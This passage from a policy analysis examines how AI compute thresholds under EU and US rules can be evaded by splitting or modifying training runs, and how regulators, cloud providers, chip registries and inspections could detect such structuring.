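The company doesn't become a provider under the one-third criterion, because 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP is only about 28% of the original compute. Section 3.2.2 of the guidelines, on modified models with systemic risk, doesn't apply either, because it covers only original models already classified as having systemic risk and only modifiers that have become providers. The original developer isn't responsible for the modification, because the company didn't make it on the developer's behalf. So nobody has to assess the model's systemic risks, although a single developer that did all the training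 would have had to notify the Commission.

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed adding the compute used to train the original model to the compute used to modify it. If the sum exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it, the modifier would have had to assess the whole modified model. The Commission explained in this draft that nobody would otherwise have assessed the modified model's risks, because the original was too small to require an assessment. The final guidelines do not contain this condition.

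| Modification of the 9 × 10^24 model | Total | Modifier's status in the April 2025 draft | Modifier's status in the July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^24 | Provider with ordinary duties | Not a provider |
| 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.15 × 10^25 | Provider with systemic-risk duties | Not a provider |
| 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^25 | Provider with systemic-risk duties | Provider, probably with systemic-risk duties |
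| 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, if the modifier cannot know or estimate the original compute | 1.15 × 10^25 | Provider with ordinary duties | Provider with at least ordinary duties |

The draft gave ordinary duties to far more modifiers because its threshold for them was only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. The entry for 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP under the final guidelines is uncertain. Section 3.2.2 does not mention this case, but the annex on counting compute includes the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds on. If that applies here, the new provider's model totals 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP and is above the threshold.

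With a single modification, the gap is fairly narrow. It affects only originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third to anything smaller would not reach the threshold. The gap widens when several companies modify the same model. If four unrelated companies each added 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in turn to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25, nearly twice the threshold, and none of them would meet the one-third criterion.

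The Commission could still act in such a case, because the guidelines are not binding and the one-third threshold is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification changed the model significantly, and officials could argue that 28% more compute did so. But a company that had relied on the published threshold would have good reason to object, and the Commission would need evidence of what the model can do.

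The gap also gives a developer a reason to have another company finish the training. If the developer paid for that work and received the weights, the Commission could treat it as done on the developer's behalf and use the total. If the other company trained and sold the model for its own profit, the Commission would need evidence of an agreement, and it is unclear whether an agreement between equals would be enough. A rule based on the sum would avoid this question.

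### Small modifications and the case for a simple line

Critics object that the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the model changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a compute threshold is relatively easy to measure but would miss changes that increase risk but use little compute, such as a small amount of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. The paper also calls any such threshold somewhat arbitrary and warns that companies could stop just below it.

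The relative threshold creates another difficulty for very large models. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, an outside company could use almost 10^26 FLOP to modify it without meeting the criterion. That is almost ten times the amount at which a new model would fall under the systemic-risk rules. The original provider will have assessed its own version, but it can hardly foresee the effects of so much further training by another company.

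The European Commission defends the relative threshold by arguing that training on the same amount of data takes more compute in a model with more parameters. With the same fixed limit for every model, a company could use much less data on a large model than on a small one before it became a provider. This is a good argument for treating ordinary fine-tuning of large and small models equally, but it is less persuasive for systemic risk, where the EU's main threshold is a fixed amount of compute.

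The Commission also wanted a criterion that companies could check easily. In the draft, it argued that this would limit the burden on the many companies that must check whether they are providers, and that benchmarks were still too immature to test reliably whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes the final approach as pragmatic, because companies that make only minor changes do not have to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), no publicly available model met even the draft's much lower threshold for modifications in April 2025, so the choice between the two thresholds would have affected few companies. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026, which makes the question more pressing.

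Officials could instead test whether the model behaves differently. A study for the Commission's research service, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), proposes comparing the abilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to individual questions. It also considers indirect measures, such as the amount of compute and data used for the modification. Behavioural tests, unlike compute totals, could detect a modification that removes safeguards using little compute. But a company can run these tests only after making the modification, whereas it can compare two amounts of compute beforehand.

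Simplicity does not justify leaving out the sum, though, because a company that can check whether its modification exceeds a third of the original compute already has both numbers and only needs to add them. The better reason for caution is that a sum with no minimum contribution would affect many companies that add very little compute themselves.

### When the rules add too much

Suppose a popular open model took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the draft's rule, any company that adapted it using a little over 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the original compute, would have had to assess the entire model's systemic risks. Hundreds of companies might repeat almost the same assessment, while the original developer, which knows the model best, would not have to do one.

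A minimum contribution would solve most of this problem. The authority could apply the sum only to companies whose own modifications used more than, for example, the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for fine-tuning. The company in the worked case, at 28%, would then have to notify, but one that added 1% would not. A model could still grow through additions by several companies that each stayed below 15%, so the authority would need another way to deal with such models. It could ask the original developer for a new assessment, or designate the model because of its capabilities.

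A worse mistake would be to count the compute of independent users of the same model toward each other's totals. If 500 companies each used 10^23 FLOP to adapt a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, their work would add up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Including the original training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the American threshold. Yet no version would contain more than 6.01 × 10^25 FLOP of training, because none was built on another. A lineage rule avoids this mistake if it counts only the training of a model and its ancestors, but an authority would make the mistake if it treated everyone who used the model as one project.

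Rules based on ownership can add together compute used for unrelated models. Suppose an investor holds 10% of three companies, which train a weather model, a translation model and a chatbot with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each. Under commodity law's ownership test, the investor would have to count all 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding up holdings makes sense for soybeans, because the contracts are interchangeable and a large total can move the price, but training a weather model adds nothing to what the chatbot can do. Raising the ownership test to 50% would combine fewer companies, but a large corporate group could still exceed the threshold with unrelated models.

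A better rule would therefore use ownership to identify the responsible company and lineage to decide which runs to add together. The parent of the two subsidiaries would answer for their shared model but would not have to add the compute of every other model in the group. The partners in the joint venture could be made jointly responsible because of an agreement between them, rather than ownership.

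### Knowledge requirements and independent affiliates

A company that downloads a model may be unable to find out how much compute was used to train it, and it would be unfair to punish the company for a total it could not have known. A knowledge requirement addresses this. Similarly, banks have to combine cash deposits only if they know that the deposits are for the same person. But a company can then benefit from not asking. The draft EU guidelines reduced this problem by also covering modifiers who could "reasonably be expected to know" the total.

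A company that modifies an open model could often make a rough estimate of the compute used to train it. The company has the weights and can count the parameters, so it needs only the number of training tokens. If the developer has published neither that number nor the total compute, the company could ask for them before spending millions of dollars on further training. A law could make this easier by requiring every developer of a large open model to publish its total training compute.

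The fallback in the final guidelines, by contrast, puts modifiers at a disadvantage if they don't know the original figure. In the worked case, a modifier that could not know or estimate that figure would have to compare its 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP with 3.3 × 10^22. Its compute would be about 75 times that limit, so it would become a provider and take on a provider's duties. This is a strange result, because a company that made the same modification but knew the figure would not become a provider. The rule gives modifiers a good reason to ask for the figure, but it is harsh on a company that asked and received no answer.

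Legislators could also copy the exemptions in commodity law for companies that have the same owner but trade independently. To qualify, an AI developer would have to show that it shares no weights, private training data or planning staff with its affiliates. Weight sharing should be easier to check than whether two traders have talked, because a company cannot continue training an affiliate's model without receiving the weights. An authority could compare the affiliates' records of where each model's starting weights came from. Private text used for distillation is harder to trace, since it may look like any other training data.

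Sharing chips or electricity should not disqualify a company from the exemption, because it does not combine the training of two models. If the law adds up training runs by model lineage, few affiliates would need the exemption, because unrelated projects are counted separately anyway. The exemption would matter more if the law added up everything a corporate group trains, because honest companies would then have to prove that their projects are independent.

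## Detecting divided training across cloud providers and data centres

An authority can add up the compute used in separate training runs only if somebody tells it about all of them. A developer that is avoiding the rule will not report them, and a cloud provider has records only of its own customers. If the developer owns its data centres, cloud providers may have no record of the training.

Suppose again that a developer trains one model in four runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and that the threshold is 10^26.

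| Where the runs take place | What a cloud provider can see | Who could find the total of 1.2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, one account | All four runs | The provider |
| One provider, four accounts in the names of four subsidiaries | 3 × 10^25 per account | The provider, if it checks who owns the subsidiaries |
| Four providers | 3 × 10^25 each | An authority that receives reports from all four |
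| The developer's own data centres | Nothing | An authority with access to the developer's records |

Providers must also report jobs well below the legal threshold. If they reported only customers that exceeded 10^26 FLOP, an authority would not learn about a developer that split its training across four providers and stayed below that figure at each one.

### Customer identification, from proposal to law

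In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they require airlines to check passengers' identities and keep records. Providers would verify who their large customers are, record how much computing each uses, and refuse service to those that break the rules. For billing, they already collect most of the data this requires, such as the number and type of chips and the hours of use. From these data they can estimate the number of operations and often tell whether a job is training, without reading the customer's code. They cannot currently verify details such as the kind of training data without access to the code and data.

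The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) had already proposed a narrower version in January 2024, which would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report transactions that could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024). These reports would not have covered an American developer that divided its training between American providers, so Heim and colleagues wanted to include domestic customers.

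The Department of Commerce's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers was never finalised, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The proposal rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

Customer checks returned through export controls in May 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, issued a warning to chip suppliers. They could need a licence to supply foreign cloud providers that used the chips to train models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). The warning concerned models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

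A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give such a company access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance, a measure of chip speed). That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

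The rule requires suppliers to add up the capacity of linked data centres, so Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) warns that spreading a cloud service over several sites does not necessarily avoid the limit. Suppliers must also check the customer's ultimate parent and include customers that train models on a restricted company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

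Suppliers gain little by not asking questions, because the rule counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, according to Jones Day's summary, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

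The rule has large gaps as a tool against compute structuring. It measures the capacity available to a customer rather than the operations used to train a model, and it does not cover developers based in the United States or Europe. It adds up capacity only across linked sites, so a customer that rents from unconnected operators may stay below the limit at each one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

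The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

### How Seferis and Fist would add up the jobs

The most detailed proposal for finding divided training comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They make five assumptions:

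1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can handle the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.
2. Providers can record the hardware, duration, operations and network traffic of each job without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. Providers know who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central authority, using identifiers instead of customers' names.
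5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. A typical run takes about 100 days.

The fourth assumption is the furthest from current practice. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it needs agreement between governments, although they think providers might share some information voluntarily.

They aim to make undetected divided training slow rather than impossible. They consider the method successful if avoiding detection takes a developer at least three years, because by then other models will have overtaken the developer's and the authority will have had time to respond.

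The method uses four quantities:

| Quantity | Where the limit lies | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | The legal threshold for combined jobs; about a hundredth of it for a single job | Large amounts of training, including in pieces |
| Operations per second | Low enough that a frontier model would take three to four years | Fast training, however many jobs it consists of |
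| Bandwidth between machines within a job | Close to the speed of the best connections between chips | Jobs in which chips constantly exchange updates, as they do in training |
| Data exchanged between separate jobs | Well below what joint training of a frontier model would normally need | Simultaneous jobs that train the same model |

The provider first classifies each job. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as training or if it exceeds all three limits, which are for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth. An undeclared job that exceeds only one or two of the limits counts as potential training, and the provider ignores one that is below all three.

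The remaining jobs are then added up for each customer:

1. Take every period between the start of the customer's first job and the end of its last.
2. Add up the operations of consecutive jobs in that period, and divide the sum by the time they took to get the rate.
3. Do the same for simultaneous jobs that exchange more data than the limit allows.
4. Combine the consecutive and simultaneous jobs and calculate the total and the rate again.

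If any total or rate exceeds its limit, the authority inspects the customer's work.

### Why a rate is harder to avoid than a total

Three years contain about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds. A developer that uses 10^26 operations over this period therefore averages

10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.05 × 10^18

or about 10^18 operations per second. To finish sooner, it must compute faster. Finishing in 18 months takes about 2.1 × 10^18 operations per second, and finishing in 100 days takes 1.2 × 10^19.

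Suppose each of the four runs in the example takes 30 days and the next starts immediately. The developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 120 days, or about 1.2 × 10^19 per second, which is more than ten times the limit. If it divided the same work into 400 consecutive jobs, each would be a hundredth of the size of one of the original runs, but the rate would be the same. Pausing between runs would lower the average over the whole period, but the method also applies the limit to shorter periods, and each 30-day run exceeds it by itself.

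The drawback is that a customer can exceed the rate without doing much computing in total. A job that runs at 2 × 10^18 operations per second for one day uses 1.7 × 10^23 operations, less than a five-hundredth of 10^26. The method would still flag the job, even if it were a climate simulation or a chatbot answering questions.

Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they consider a missed training run worse. They assume that unnecessary inspections would not cost much, since only a few companies can pay for frontier training. But 10^18 operations per second takes only about 1,000 H100 processors at full speed, and far more companies can rent that many than can train a frontier model.

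Many more ordinary customers would exceed the rate limit over time, because Seferis and Fist would lower their limits as algorithms improve. They cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After two years the rate limit would be about 1.2 × 10^17 operations per second, or roughly 120 H100s at full speed.

Seferis and Fist argue that detection is feasible if their assumptions hold. They report no field trial and no measured false-alarm rate. They note that the workload data some cloud providers have published do not represent frontier training, so nobody knows whether the method would flag ten customers a year or thousands.

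The argument about disguised jobs is more persuasive. A developer might try to make training look like another kind of work by adding other activity, but this can't reduce the operations that training needs, so the job still exceeds the limits.

The method does not check which weights a run started from, so it would flag a developer that trained four unrelated models one after another. It is therefore suitable for choosing whom to inspect, but the inspector would need a lineage rule to decide whether the runs belong together. Because it adds up jobs by customer, it could also miss companies that act in concert unless the authority already knew about their agreement and grouped them.

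### Training across distant sites

When several groups of machines train copies of one model at the same time, they have to combine what the copies have learned. Traditionally they did this after every training step, which required moving enormous amounts of data over very fast connections. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe newer methods that reduce this communication by a factor of up to 500. They conclude that dividing a run between cloud providers has become significantly more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

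Providers might still notice how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which addresses. Kryś and colleagues think this would be difficult unless providers shared information, and they think developers could probably disguise the traffic pattern. They also warned that work on customer identification and monitoring was progressing too slowly.

Seferis and Fist anticipated part of this objection. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction in communication would leave a detectable amount of data when training a frontier model, because a training job normally exchanges no data with the outside world. But they concede that their method fails if separate groups can train with almost no communication. Detection would be harder still if each group could also be small.

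The cited experiments involved models with at most a billion parameters. By 2026 developers had trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP, so how well these methods work for the largest models remains uncertain. Even so, a detection system that depends on these methods failing would be a poor long-term choice.

The objection affects only the check on data exchanged between jobs. An authority could drop that check and add up the compute used by all of a customer's large simultaneous jobs, whether or not they exchange data. It would then find the divided run, provided it knew that the same customer was behind every job. This would cause more false alarms, because if a company trained one model while serving another to the public, the authority would count both together.

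Distance between sites is weak evidence of evasion. The largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts of power, and a single site often cannot supply enough. Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. A rule that treated every multi-site run as suspicious would mostly flag companies that split training because they could not get enough power at one site.

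Some researchers think the danger to monitoring is overstated. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only around a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing power for frontier models, even when several sites are combined. A government could track these companies' chip purchases and have cloud providers share information about large customers. This argument is strong for the largest models but weaker for a cap as low as the draft treaty's, because many more organisations own enough chips to exceed it. The article also notes that reinforcement learning needs less communication than pre-training, so training may become easier to divide as reinforcement learning makes up more of it.

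Kryś and colleagues distinguish training that one organisation coordinates across several sites from training to which many volunteers contribute without a central coordinator. In the second case, an authority might see all the computing and still find no developer to hold responsible. No training system was fully decentralised when they wrote, but some startups were aiming for this.

### Checking declared and undeclared runs in the EU

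A developer can evade the EU threshold by understating the compute for a declared run or by not declaring a run at all. Erben and colleagues examine both problems in a study for the European Commission. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

Officials can check a declared training run by comparing two estimates of its compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the number of parameters and training tokens. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Officials could make a third estimate from the electricity used. The Commission already has the power to request this information.

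Close to the threshold the comparison is much less useful, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Suppose that a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the basis of parameters and tokens. It used 8,000 H100s for 60 days, each capable of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, at an assumed utilisation of 40%. The hardware estimate is

8,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

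The two figures differ by a factor of about 1.8, which is within the normal range, but only the second is above the EU threshold of 10^25.

The developer also supplies all the figures, so if it leaves one of its four runs out of both estimates, the estimates will still agree. Officials can reduce this risk by asking cloud providers for records of what hardware the developer had and for how long. These records give an upper limit on the training compute used on that hardware, since the developer may have used some of the time for other work. They are less independent when the developer and the provider are closely linked or belong to the same company.

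Jurisdiction is a further obstacle, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records to prove compliance. Honest developers might well agree, but a developer that had divided its training to avoid the threshold would have no reason to request records that showed it had done so.

To find undeclared runs, officials need to know who has enough computing power to carry them out. Cloud providers could establish who their large customers are, how they are structured and who ultimately owns them. Officials could also map large computing clusters from public announcements, chip sales, energy use and satellite images. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. Officials could not tell from such a map whether those with enough computing power had used it to train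 a large model.

Officials can also look for undeclared training by checking whether the finished model does much better on tests than scaling laws would predict from its declared compute. This would work even if the developer had divided the training between many providers. Better data or algorithms can also raise scores, so an unexpectedly high score justifies questions but does not prove that the developer left out a training run.

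Employees may know about training runs that don't appear in outside records, and the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations. Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that would record their own activity for inspectors, which could reveal both understated and undeclared training. The technology is not yet available and would need worldwide cooperation.

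### Registering chips and clusters

If a developer uses its own data centres, an authority can require it to register the hardware. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster just below that limit could complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. Many clusters big enough for a reportable training run therefore did not have to be reported. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a far lower limit, the speed of 16 H100s.

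In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a model of distributed training that developers could stay under registration thresholds for computing clusters too. He recommends several measures to make this harder.

A **chip registry** would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an AI chip. An authority could then add up a developer's chips across all buildings, which applies the common-control test to hardware. Divided training is also less efficient, so a developer needs more chips for the same result and has more chips to hide. The registry's weakness is the chips bought before it existed.

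Future chips could also show roughly where they are by replying to signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Current chips lack this function, and manufacturers cannot add it to many of those already in use.

In 2026 a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported chips. The Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Location tracking would help against smuggling, but it would not give the government a record of chips that stay in the United States. Malaysia has chosen a simpler approach and will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power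 use, according to The Vanguard USA.

**Memory limits.** Existing and proposed registration rules consider only a cluster's speed. Rahman would also require registration above a certain amount of chip memory, because memory helps determine how large a model a site can train. He proposes a threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. A second limit would make evasion more expensive and require more sites, though he does not claim that it would prevent evasion.

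He considers the burden low because a typical AI server has half that amount. But a university department with three such servers would have to register, so the limit is reasonable only if registration is quick and carries no further duties. Officials also wouldn't learn from the registration what the department was training.

**Whistleblowers.** A developer that operates many sites needs people to buy, install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report the developer. Rahman points to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The Senate has passed a bill that would create similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. A reward programme needs no new hardware, and informants can supply the internal messages that an intent test depends on. It is less useful when a developer runs four jobs one after another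 in a single data centre, because this takes no extra staff and most employees would see nothing unusual. It also works poorly against a foreign government that controls the project and can punish informants.

**Inspections.** Officials could visit a suspected site at short notice. Rahman cites as a precedent the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia carried out on each other's territory, which he puts at 18 a year. Evidence from one site may lead inspectors to the others, but they should visit the suspected sites at the same time, because some training methods can continue after losing a site. Inspectors would also have to rely on the registry, informants or financial investigations to identify which buildings to visit.

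Rahman has little confidence in monitoring internet traffic from outside. Most traffic is encrypted, so investigators could see only its volume and destination. A cloud provider also knows which customer is using its machines and how heavily. For a developer's private sites, purchase records are probably better evidence, because large numbers of AI chips are expensive and have to be bought from a seller.

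### Commercial secrets and competition law

Records of computing use are commercially sensitive even if they contain no code, because they can reveal that a company has started training a large model and roughly when it will finish. Some cloud providers would learn this about their rivals. Google, for example, both rents out computers and develops its own models.

Seferis and Fist would let providers exchange reports directly, using identifiers instead of names. With fewer than ten providers and only a few customers of this size, a competitor could often guess which company an identifier stood for. Direct exchange could also create antitrust problems, since competition authorities are wary of rivals sharing current information about customers and sales.

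Heim and colleagues acknowledge that American and British competition authorities were already examining the close relationships between cloud providers and AI companies. They expect their proposal to have a limited effect on competition because it covers only the largest providers and customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That is plausible for duties to keep records and report to a government, but less convincing if providers exchange information directly, because companies can more easily use it against one another when there are so few of them.

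Providers could avoid most of this by reporting only to an authority, as banks send suspicious activity reports to the Treasury. The authority would add up the jobs and contact a provider only when it needed more information about one of that provider's customers. Each customer would need the same identifier at every provider, linked to its ultimate parent company, or the authority would mistake one developer with four accounts for four small developers.

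The authority would then hold a detailed record of the whole industry's training plans, which would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. It could reduce the damage from a leak by collecting only the customer's identifier and each job's dates, total operations and rate, and by deleting records of small jobs after a few years. However, deletion would make a lineage rule harder to enforce, because a developer may return to old weights after the authority has deleted the record of their training.
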